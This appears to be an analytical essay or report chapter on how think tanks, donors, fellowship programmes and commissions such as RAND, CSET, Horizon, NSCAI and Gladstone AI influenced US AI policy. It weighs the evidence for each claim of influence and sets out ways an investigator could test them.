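The conclusion about mandatory reports matters most to RAND's critics and admirers, because these reports were the order's main new requirement for AI companies. That conclusion relies partly on Politico's account of the drafts. If the account is wrong and RAND gave only early recommendations, the April testimony would still make it likely that RAND had some influence on the content, but officials would deserve more of the credit or blame.

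### Normal work or an influence operation?

People who see nothing improper in this can point out that advising the government is RAND's job, and it runs four federally funded research centres. Officials dealing with a technical subject often need outside help, and they can delete what they are sent. The changes to Alstott's recommendations suggest that they did so, or at least that RAND didn't get everything it wanted. RAND had also presented its main ideas to Senate committees under its own name.

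Critics reply that a public hearing is very different from private drafts, which most people learned about only after the order was signed. They add that a donor with strong views on AI risk was funding some of RAND's work. Matheny was also one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, a company the order would affect. Cruz argued that the order protected powerful, established AI companies.

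That last argument is the weakest. When Commerce proposed its detailed rule in 2024, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced. The reporting requirement would therefore have burdened established companies first. A later rival would have had to report only after it could afford a training run larger than almost any before.

The argument about donors is harder to settle. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, which is critical of this network, cautions that Matheny's ties to CSET do not mean the think tank or its donors dictated his opinions in government. The same caution applies to RAND's grants. But a donor can increase the influence of people who already agree with it by paying for more of their time, without dictating their opinions.

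The term "influence operation" suggests that a sponsor directed the work or that someone concealed it from the officials involved. Testing this would require knowing who first asked for the drafts, whether officials knew about the grants, whether Open Philanthropy had any say in the text, and whether groups with other views got the same chance. The public evidence supports the simpler description that a think tank had unusual access and used it to promote proposals it had already published. Critics can still fairly object that the public should have known about the drafts at the time.

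### The withdrawal of the order and the reporting rule

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By then, Commerce had collected the information once, through a mandatory survey issued on 26 January 2024. The permanent rule, which would have required quarterly reports from companies above 10²⁶ operations, was still a proposal.

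In September 2026 The Lever, an investigative news outlet, linked the end of that rule to donations from the AI industry. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) quotes Freddy Brewster's original report as describing "money in, regulations out". The table adds the revocation to the reported dates. All four donations went to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

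| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Commerce proposes the reporting rule |
| January 2025 | Tools for Humanity, a company Sam Altman co-founded, gives $5 million |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order |
| March 2025 | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz give a combined $9 million |
| June 2025 | Elon Musk gives $5 million |
| September 2025 | OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife give a combined $25 million |
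| By December 2025 | The administration formally withdraws the rule |

Three of the four gifts came after Trump had revoked the order, so they can't have caused the revocation unless donors had promised them earlier. The fourth, from Tools for Humanity, came a week before the inauguration, according to the Brennan Center. But it is a poor explanation for the revocation, because the Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal the order, and a RAND paper from April 2024, which Cruz's letter quotes, had warned that a new president could overturn it. Earlier contact between the industry and the campaign might explain the revocation better, but that would need separate evidence.

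The rule is a better candidate, since all four gifts came before it was withdrawn. The Lever emphasises that the withdrawal came less than three months after the largest gift. But the gifts were made in January, March, June and September, so almost any date in 2025 would have fallen within about three months of one. The short interval is therefore little evidence that the money mattered.

There are also simpler explanations. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that many of Trump's officials had believed fears about AI were greatly overstated. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation might kill the industry. On 26 September the White House asked the public to identify federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Seeks Industry Input on Laws and Rules* (2025). An administration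 with these views had reason to drop a rule that the Biden administration had proposed under an order Trump had already revoked, even though the Defense Production Act was still in force and would have allowed it to keep the rule.

Lobbying against the rule would be better evidence than the dates of gifts. Raw Story quotes The Lever on a "pressure campaign" by AI companies, and *Une réglementation sur l'IA était en passe d'être adoptée*, a French summary of the report, adds that OpenAI and AI investors opposed the requirement. This shows that they wanted the outcome, but to show that they caused it, an investigator would need something like a message about the rule from a donor to an official, followed by a change in the official's position.

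It would also help to separate this rule from everything else the donors wanted. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025) is about a different decision, the December 2025 order against state AI laws, which it treats as a reward for the industry's efforts to befriend Trump. Public Citizen's *Robo-Trump* counts $48.6 million that 28 technology companies gave for Trump's inauguration and ballroom, and it also connects that money to the fight over state laws. Donors may well have had several goals, and their general support for a president does not by itself show which decision it bought.

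The money also did not reliably buy what the industry wanted. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reports that by June 2026 executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling the administration's improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. A month earlier, Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, had reported that billionaires persuaded Trump directly on a particular decision, which is easier to test than influence inferred from a sequence of gifts. Yet on 2 June, eleven days after that article, Trump signed Order 14409, which asks companies to voluntarily let the government examine advanced models before release. If this was the same order, the billionaires had won at most a delay or weaker terms.

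The Lever's account is also hard to reconcile with that of Cruz, who named OpenAI among the established companies that benefited from the order. The Lever describes OpenAI as an opponent of the order's main rule. OpenAI might have liked the order in general but disliked the reports it required. In that case the reports, which are the part of the order most plausibly traceable to RAND, were not a favour to OpenAI.

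It is plausible that industry influenced the rule's withdrawal, but the evidence is weaker than the evidence that RAND influenced the reporting duty. RAND's representatives acknowledged that it had contributed, and Matheny had published a close match to the duty months before the order. The public evidence for industry influence on the withdrawal is opposition to the rule, large gifts and timing that fits many explanations.

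## Staff who moved into government

RAND had to send its drafts to the White House from outside, but a researcher who takes a government post can write drafts as a government employee. Job moves can therefore look like the strongest way to carry ideas into government. They are also hard to interpret, because the records look much the same whether a staff member wrote a rule on a superior's orders or persuaded the superior to adopt it.

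### How outsiders enter

Outside experts join the US government by ordinary appointment, on an IPA assignment or as fellows. Appointees leave their old employer and go on the public payroll. An IPA assignment, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, lets someone work for a federal agency for up to two years, and sometimes four, while remaining an employee of a university, think tank or other eligible body. Fellows usually come through a nonprofit that selects, trains and often pays them to work in an agency or a congressional office. Some fellows enter agencies on IPA assignments, and others through Schedule A(r), a federal hiring authority for fellowships. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Resources for Federal Managers* (2023) explains both.

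According to *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), an audit by Congress's watchdog, GAO, the home institution of an IPA staff member keeps paying the salary, but the agency may reimburse all, some or none of it. The Energy Department wanted home institutions to pay at least 15% of the cost. NASA dropped a similar policy because most of its partner universities had no money for it. Politicians and reporters often say that outside groups pay for IPA staff, but showing that a donor paid for a particular place in government requires the terms of that assignment.

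Those terms should be in the written agreement for each assignment. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, from the government's personnel office (OPM), says the agreement should cover the assignment's goals, the person's supervision, how the two organisations share the cost and what each gains. But agencies no longer have to send these agreements to OPM, and its central database is badly incomplete. For the period from fiscal year 2016 to June 2019, it showed one outsider on assignment at the Energy Department, while the department counted 53. GAO asked OPM to collect complete figures, but OPM objected that this would burden agencies.

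| Route | Who pays | Main record | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appointment | The government | Job title and dates; financial disclosures for senior posts | Why officials chose this person |
| IPA assignment | The home institution, with full, partial or no reimbursement | The written agreement | No complete central list |
| Fellowship with outside pay | The nonprofit, from its donors' money | Fellows' profiles, lists of host offices, grant records | What the fellow worked on |

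GAO also found that the agencies it studied mostly arranged IPA assignments through existing professional relationships, without advertising them. Former colleagues will therefore often end up in the same office, whether or not anyone planned it.

Staff who move into government can bring knowledge, contacts, drafts and priorities. Technical knowledge may leave a clear trace, such as a threshold that few others would have chosen. Contacts show up in calendars and emails, and an investigator can compare an old draft with the official text. Priorities are the hardest to trace, because a new adviser's boss may have set them.

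### Cruz's letters to the agencies

On 1 July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Commerce Department about its IPA staff and sent similar letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department. In the Commerce letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he wrote that Biden's executive order had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and that by April they had completed everything due within 180 days despite hiring only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suggested that IPA staff might have done the work.

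A simpler explanation, mentioned in the letter itself, is that agencies gave the work to people they already employed. At the four agencies in GAO's audit, outsiders on IPA assignments made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce.

Cruz's evidence of improper influence came from press reports that Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz were paying for staff in the White House and several departments. He concluded in his letter that "large AI technology companies are influencing" policy from the inside. But Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google, and Moskovitz was a co-founder of Facebook with a stake in Anthropic. Both men may have had interests in AI policy, but a donation from either does not show that a company was giving instructions. The headline of the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, presents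 the funding as fact, although the line below it says only that companies "may be exploiting" the programme.

Cruz's questions were better than the argument that led to them. He asked for each outsider's title, office, work and written agreement, and for the number of existing employees who had taken on AI duties. Full answers would show who could shape policy, but not what anyone changed.

### CSET and the chip controls of October 2022

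On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required exporters to get a licence to send China certain high-performance chips, or computers containing them, and exporters could expect most applications to be refused. It also required Americans to get a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China.

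Jason Matheny, CSET's founder, held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. In that period he hired Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help craft AI policy on an Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. The Washington Examiner reported the arrangement in April 2026, based on documents it had obtained through a freedom-of-information request. At the time of the assignment, CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021.

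Taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work in government through the reimbursement, which counts against the idea that a donor did. But Open Philanthropy had funded much of the institution from which Matheny recruited. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". His statement addresses the charge that donors gave him orders, but not whether he persuaded the senior staff of anything, which would be a normal part of an adviser's job.

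The Examiner also points out that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in early 2021, and that the company later supported export controls. This is a poor explanation for the 2022 rule, because Anthropic's letter urging the government to keep the controls dates from 2025, and CSET was writing about chip controls in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

CSET's publications provide more specific evidence. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, published nearly three years before the rule, Khan (2019) identified photolithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon, as the main choke point in China's supply of AI chips. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the machines needed for advanced chips. Khan argued that without these and other foreign tools, Chinese factories could eventually make 90-nanometre chips at best, while leading AI chips typically needed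 16 nanometres or less.

| Subject | Khan's paper, December 2019 | The rule, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | China would stay dependent on imports from the US and its allies | Restricted exports of advanced chips to China |
| Chipmaking equipment | The main target, starting with photolithography | New controls on certain equipment |
| Allies | The US, the Netherlands and Japan would act together | The US acted alone |
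| Licences | Suggested refusing most or all applications | Refused most applications, with exceptions for some foreign-owned factories |
| Main purpose | Preserve an advantage in AI chips | Limit China's military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance |

The two texts clearly overlap on equipment and licences but nearly conflict on the chips themselves. Khan expected equipment controls to keep China buying American and allied chips, and a summary of another CSET paper described this reliance as a strategic interest of the democracies. The rule cut off some of those purchases. CSET's researchers may have changed their minds by 2022, when a CSET report found that China's military relied on American technology for its AI chips. That finding would fit the rule's military reasoning better. CSET's 2020 paper *AI Chips* explains the technology and leaves the best targets for export controls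 to other papers, so it is less of a forerunner than its title suggests.

Even if CSET's staff did bring the idea into government, it was not specific to existential risk. The rule's stated concerns include nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and human rights abuses, and many officials cared about those without having read anything by AI risk thinkers.

#### Other sources of the policy

The government had been moving in this direction for years. The Trump administration had imposed severe controls on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and Swanson (2022), in *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology*, described the new rules as similar but far wider, affecting dozens of firms. The rules also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations that the government had put on a trade blacklist between 2015 and 2021. It had listed four of them in February 2015, four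 years before Matheny founded CSET, over supercomputers it linked to nuclear weapons work. Khan's paper cites the treatment of Huawei as a model for refusing licences, so on that point the think tank had borrowed from the government.

The NSCAI, the temporary commission on AI and security, also recommended tighter chip controls in its 2021 report. But Matheny was one of its commissioners, so the report is not a fully independent source.

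Senior officials also wanted a tougher policy. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the country needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) calls Sullivan an architect of the controls, and the Examiner quotes Semafor describing Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of Biden's chip policy. These labels don't show which decision either person changed.

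Existing policy does not fully explain the rule, however. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* describes it as a fundamental change of strategy, so somebody had to decide to go beyond the earlier controls. Matheny, Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra all entered the White House shortly before that change. Chhabra had co-written a CSET paper in February 2020, and he was the National Security Council's senior director for technology when he spoke at Brookings' *Global China* (2022) a week before the rule came out. He may have been part of CSET's network, an official who already favoured competition with China, or both.

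To show that Matheny or Buchanan changed the decision, an investigator would need White House papers from before and after they arrived. The best evidence would be a memo in which one of them proposed restricting the chips, an objection from a superior or the Commerce Department, and a later paper in which the objector agreed. Matheny left the White House in June 2022, so any such memo from him should predate the rule by at least three months. If the papers instead show that Sullivan asked for the controls and Buchanan worked out the technical limits, then Buchanan carried out the decision and shaped its details. The public evidence fits this account at least as well as the first. Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, would be an obvious person to interview. He discussed the rule publicly three weeks after it was issued, in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary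 of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022).

### The Horizon fellows

Horizon's fellows became a political issue on 13 October 2023, when Brendan Bordelon of Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon counted more than a dozen fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded, working in Congress, think tanks, and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. The table lists the congressional placements and the offices' replies.

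| Office | Party in control | What the office said |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich | Democratic | The senator decides policy, and senior aides supervise the fellow |
| Senator Mike Rounds | Republican | No reply |
| Senator Todd Young | Republican | The fellow works on biosecurity and has little involvement in AI policy |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | Democratic | Would not say whether the fellow was working on AI licensing |
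| House Science Committee | Republican | The fellow works under policy staff on the committee's priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | Democratic | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and later joined the staff |

Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young worked most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation. The Washington Examiner later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This split makes party favouritism unlikely, but an organisation that wanted to influence AI law would also have good reason to work with both parties.

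Critics mainly feared that the fellows would divert lawmakers' attention. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's 2022 blueprint on AI rights, added that Congress has little patience for technology and may act only once. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, objected that Horizon's role seemed to hide the source of the money.

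The argument that fellows divert offices from existing harms depends on what those offices would otherwise have done. A fellow paid by an outside organisation adds to an office's staff, so the office can take up catastrophic risk without dropping its work on discrimination. A senator's own time is harder to expand. To show diversion, an investigator would have to find a hearing or bill on existing harms that an office dropped or postponed to work on a fellow's subject.

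Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme does not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said that the funder had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that fellows and host offices choose each other after about ten weeks of part-time training. Horizon also refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. One early fellow helped to run a federal programme for free Covid tests and masks, which is hard to reconcile with a coordinated plan to influence AI policy.

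Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that weakens the denial about screening. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the organisation valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Being interested in a risk is different from believing it is likely, but a programme that looks for people with the interest will probably attract many who hold the belief.

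Others repeated the claim in stronger terms. Four days after the Politico article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" and that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy". The newsletter did not name Horizon or anyone who had replied to the charges. Cruz's letter to Commerce then cited Politico for the critics' concerns. The core allegation therefore has only one source, the Politico article.

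#### Two bills to investigate

Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to develop advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI, but the idea had other routes into Congress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had directly urged Congress to adopt licensing, and in April 2023 RAND's Jeff Alstott wrote in an e-mail that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties.

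It is also unclear whose interests licensing would have served. Raji thought it would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine argued that such rules would burden large companies most, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". If a draft from before the fellow's first day already contained the licence, the fellow did not introduce it. A record showing that Blumenthal had preferred something else, then agreed to licensing after the fellow argued for it, would be evidence that the fellow changed his decision.

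The other bill, the GAIN AI Act, would give American customers priority over foreign ones for top chips. It was introduced by Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Someone who knew the fellowship programme socially told the newspaper that fellows disagreed about export controls, so the placement alone does not show what this fellow wanted. To determine whether the fellow influenced the bill, the investigator would need to know Banks's position on chip exports before the fellow arrived, and who proposed and edited the priority rule.

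Politico and the Examiner say that the IPA lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress, but GAO and OPM describe only assignments to federal agencies, so an investigator probably won't find an IPA agreement for a Senate fellow. The freedom-of-information law does not cover Congress, so interviews with an office's permanent staff may be the only way to learn who proposed what.

### The AAAS fellows

The AI industry helped to pay for a similar programme. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico article, describes six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed in the Senate in autumn 2023. AAAS has run science fellowships for 50 years, but the idea for this group came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and OpenAI. He suggested it to the head of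 AAAS over dinner in July and asked friends in the industry for money.

| | Horizon | AAAS's AI fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Size in late 2023 | More than a dozen, in Congress, agencies and think tanks | Six, all in Senate offices |
| Money | Mainly Open Philanthropy at first | About 35% from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia; the rest from foundations, nonprofits and individuals |
| Funders' role, according to the organisers | No active part in selection or placement | No influence on selection or placement |
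| Critics' main fear | Congress will neglect the harms of existing AI | Congress will neglect the harms of existing AI |

This arrangement is at least as open to objection as Horizon's, because the companies had a direct financial interest in the laws under discussion. Tim Stretton, the watchdog official who criticised Horizon, objected to both. Mundie defended the arrangement by saying that good policy requires advice from people building the technology. He also said that the companies had not known of the idea in advance, and OpenAI confirmed that he had not acted on its behalf.

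Critics of both programmes predicted that Congress would neglect biased or inaccurate systems. If it did, that would not show whether Open Philanthropy's fellows or the industry's were responsible, or whether Congress would have neglected those systems anyway. Heinrich and Rounds both had a fellow from each programme. Horizon had also given AAAS $150,000 to help launch its AI fellowship, so the funding was not fully separate either.

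More specific provisions could distinguish the two groups' influence. An exemption for models sold by the industry fellows' sponsors would point towards those fellows, and a duty to test for biological weapons would point towards Horizon's. Either way, the investigator would still need to establish that the office had intended something different before the fellow proposed the change. Comparing many offices with and without fellows would also help, though offices that ask for an AI fellow already care about AI.

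Short placements may limit what either group can achieve. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Bordelon that technology fellows typically leave within a year or two. At TechCongress, an older fellowship that no longer takes corporate money, two-thirds of fellows want to stay in Congress and just under a third do. If an office keeps pursuing a fellow's idea after the fellow leaves, it has probably adopted the idea, which is better evidence of influence than anything the fellow wrote while there.

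### Researchers at the safety institutes

The British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023 and then recruited researchers to staff them. Paul Christiano joined the American institute, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined the British one. The governments created these posts for safety work, so safety researchers who test models there are doing the job they were hired to do. The recruits could have influenced the decision to create the institutes only if they had lobbied for it beforehand.

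Critics have interpreted Christiano's appointment in two opposite ways. In a letter to Commerce, Cruz lists it as evidence that AI companies had friends in the administration, because Christiano once ran a team at OpenAI. Other critics see Christiano as a representative of the AI safety movement. Cruz also calls Christiano head of the institute, but Elizabeth Kelly was its director and Christiano led its work on AI safety. An investigator who repeated this error would credit Christiano with Kelly's decisions.

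Politico's October article claimed more broadly that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "now largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but it gave no names or numbers to support this.

A researcher at an institute could still change which dangers it tests for, how it tests for them and what happens after a bad result. An investigator could show this with test plans from before and after the researcher arrived, if only the later plan covered, say, models' ability to deceive their testers, and the researcher had recommended adding it. The evidence would be stronger if managers had wanted to spend the money on something else. To claim an effect beyond the institute, the investigator would also need to find a minister or company that had planned to go ahead with a release and changed that plan because of the test.

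## Reports that governments commissioned

Commissioned reports are easier to trace than documents written inside an agency. Agency staff rarely sign what they write, so an investigator may never find out what they proposed. A commissioned report has a client, a delivery date, named authors and usually a list of recommendations that anyone can compare with later laws.

Commissioned reports can still mislead readers about where a policy came from, because the government may have wanted backing more than advice. Officials who have already settled on a policy can pick authors who share their view, or word the assignment so narrowly that only one answer fits. When the policy follows, the report looks like its cause because it came first.

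### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress set up the NSCAI through the defence act for fiscal year 2019. According to NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report, its task was to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence. The act also told the commissioners to examine ethical concerns and the risks of military use. But a commission asked how to advance AI was unlikely to tell Congress to slow down, so its call in March 2021 for faster adoption and much more money is weak evidence of who influenced it.

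Members of Congress or their committees nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, and cabinet secretaries nominated the other three, according to NSCAI. Four commissioners worked for large technology companies. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientist and Andrew Moore led AI at Google Cloud, VentureBeat reported. Eric Schmidt, the chair, sat on the board of Google's parent company until 2019 and later invested in Rebellion Defense, a Pentagon contractor. *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021), a Wired article, reports that these companies compete for military contracts.

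Government departments supplied some of NSCAI's staff. Its *Letter from the Executive Director* acknowledges the loan of civilian and military personnel, and its *Staff List* includes Army, Navy and Air Force officers.

AI risk thinkers had fewer connections to the commission. The clearest connection is Jason Matheny, who founded CSET while the commission was at work and had earlier worked at Oxford University, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). But Richard Burr, the senator who nominated him, chaired the Intelligence Committee, and Matheny had run the intelligence agencies' research arm, which is enough to explain the choice. Matthew Gentzel, a member of the research staff, has worked at OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. Longview's *Matthew Gentzel* gives no dates for these jobs, so it is unclear whether he could have brought ideas from OpenAI to the commission.

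#### Defence concerns and industry concerns

Schmidt and three other commissioners presented the main recommendations to two House subcommittees on 12 March 2021. As Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Written Testimony*, summarised them, the government should

- make the military ready to use AI widely by 2025;
- create a White House technology council led by the vice president;
- open an academy to train digital experts for government;
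- stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics, and coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment with allies;
- double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, a figure the Senate's AI roadmap took up in 2024.

The commission's defence mandate explains most of this list. Industry's interests are hard to separate from that mandate, because a military that adopts AI quickly has to buy it from companies.

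The commission proposed a national infrastructure for AI research that included cloud computing, and all four companies with an executive among the commissioners sold cloud computing. Those companies would have had less to gain from government-owned supercomputers. A record of who preferred the cloud, and why, would be better evidence of industry influence than the membership list. An investigator could look for one in the plenary sessions the commission streamed, the more than 700 pages of drafts it posted for comment and the more than 2,500 pages it released in response to freedom-of-information requests.

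#### What AI risk groups asked for

In September 2020 three organisations concerned with catastrophic risk wrote to the commission: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The table compares some requests in their *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) with the commissioners' testimony six months later.

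| Request | Commission's position | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Do not focus only on competition between great powers | Organise the government to win a technology competition with China | None; nearly the opposite |
| Study international limits on autonomous weapons, including a ban | A global ban is neither feasible nor in US interests | None |
| Keep humans in control of AI connected to nuclear weapons | Affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use, and ask Russia and China to do the same | Weak, since this was already US policy |
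| Hold talks on AI safety with rivals as well as allies | Set up venues to discuss AI and crisis stability with competitors | Some, but the subject is narrower |
| Bring pandemics into the commission's main work | Make biosecurity a top priority | Weak, since Covid had already prompted three papers by the commission |
| Pay particular attention to artificial general intelligence in official forecasts | Not in the testimony | None |

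The groups did best where they asked for something that existing policy or the pandemic already favoured. In March 2020 the commission had proposed an expert body to brief security agencies on AI ethics once a year. The groups endorsed the idea but wanted two briefings a year, so they can't be credited with the body, though they might be credited with a second yearly briefing. The privacy group EPIC was also disappointed. Its *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) welcomed the proposed audits and risk assessments but complained that the commission had not asked Congress for the substantive limits on AI that EPIC had urged.

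#### How many recommendations became law

The most common figure is that lawmakers put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defence act for fiscal year 2021. Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, gave that number to The Batch for *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), and ExecutiveGov (2021) gives the commission's own figure as "over 19". Neither source gives the total number of recommendations, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from them.

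That act also became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the final report appeared, so the 19 must have come from the commission's earlier reports and memos and were not results of the final report. A search for the final report's influence can start with the next year's act, which included several of the commission's recommendations, as CNAS (2021) observed.

The Batch, citing Wired, also reports that the recommendations were included in more than 190 laws in 2021. This can't be right, because Congress passed fewer than 100 laws that year. The number may have referred to bills or individual provisions.

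Rigler also credited the commission with a new cyberspace bureau at the State Department. But the department had told Congress about its plan for the bureau in June 2019, a month before the commission's first report. The commission may have helped advance the plan, though it can't have been the source.

The commissioners supplied draft laws and executive orders with the report, and Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* describes a campaign to get proposals into the next defence act. *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (Miller, 2021) reports that after the commission closed in October 2021, its team continued in a think tank with Schmidt's backing. If Congress adopted a proposal in 2023, the think tank's lobbying may have mattered more than the report.

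### Gladstone AI's Action Plan

The State Department paid $250,000 for *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), which set out an "action plan" to keep people from turning advanced AI into weapons and developers from losing control of it. Harris, Harris and Beall all worked for Gladstone AI, a small company that the brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris had founded.

VentureBeat reported that the project began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, so the alarm that followed ChatGPT can't explain why it started. Somebody at the State Department was already interested in the subject, and an investigator should find out who that was and where the interest came from.

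The plan drew on consultations with more than 200 people, including government employees and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, according to extracts from Time magazine's report in Slashdot's *US Must Move 'Decisively' To Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*. Any given proposal may therefore have come from a company's safety researchers or from the officials the plan was meant to advise.

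The plan's main proposal was a federal agency with the power to license the training and release of the most capable models. It also recommended that Congress make it illegal to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power. It called on the government to tighten controls on AI chips, fund safety research and consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights.

The plan's first page carries a notice that the authors' views "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State". Such notices are routine, so this one doesn't show that the department disliked the plan, but it would be a mistake to cite the plan as government policy. News coverage made that mistake easier. Claims Journal (2024), for example, opened by attributing claims to a "State Department-commissioned report". The connection to the department probably won the authors more attention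 than they would have had alone. VentureBeat noted that one of them, Mark Beall, had by then left Gladstone to run a super PAC for AI safety, which launched on the day the plan came out.

By December 2026 Congress had not created the agency or the licence, and had set no limit on computing power. The Biden administration did tighten its chip controls after the plan appeared, but it had introduced them in October 2022, the month Gladstone began work, so the tightening is weak evidence of Gladstone's influence. Smaller proposals may have fared better. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT has taken place in the annual defence acts, so those are the first place to look for such proposals.

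Gladstone's case shows that a government can commission a report, receive strong recommendations and ignore nearly all of them. Anyone who studies only famous reports will miss such cases and overestimate what reports achieve.

### Following up every recommendation

The same procedure works for either report:

1. List every recommendation before looking up any results, and split those that contain several requests.
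2. Check whether officials had announced, drafted or funded each one before the authors started work.
3. Record what happened to it, with a date and a document. A law that creates a programme without money for it counts as partial adoption.
4. Note who else asked for the same thing.
5. Publish the whole list, including the failures.

The table applies the second and third steps to five of the NSCAI's recommendations. They illustrate the coding and are not a representative sample.

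| Recommendation | Already under way in March 2021? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026 | No, not on this scale | Failed |
| A technology council led by the vice president | No | Failed |
| A national infrastructure for AI research | Yes: Congress had just ordered a plan for one | Partly adopted, with a pilot from 2024 |
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment, coordinated with allies | In part | Partly adopted: the US acted alone in 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023 |
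| A commitment from Russia and China to human control of nuclear weapons | No; only the US policy existed | Partly adopted: China's president affirmed the principle with Biden in 2024 |

Congress made part of this work easier. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes the Pentagon's duty to report on the recommendations it received from the commission, including how much it was spending on each activity.

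The Future of Defense Task Force (2023), a group in the House of Representatives, also published a review of all 55 of its recommendations. It judged 14 fully or nearly implemented, 34 partly implemented or started, and seven stalled or facing serious barriers. The success rate is 25% if only the 14 count and 87% if the 34 count as well. Both figures are defensible, so readers need to see the categories.

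The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same act as the NSCAI, also graded all 82 of its proposals. MeriTalk reported that 22% were in force, another 57% were close or on track, and 4.9% faced significant barriers. But the act required this commission's leaders to include members of Congress (FDD, 2025), who could put their own recommendations into bills. The NSCAI had no sitting lawmakers, so a lower score for it would not show that its ideas were worse or its members less persuasive.

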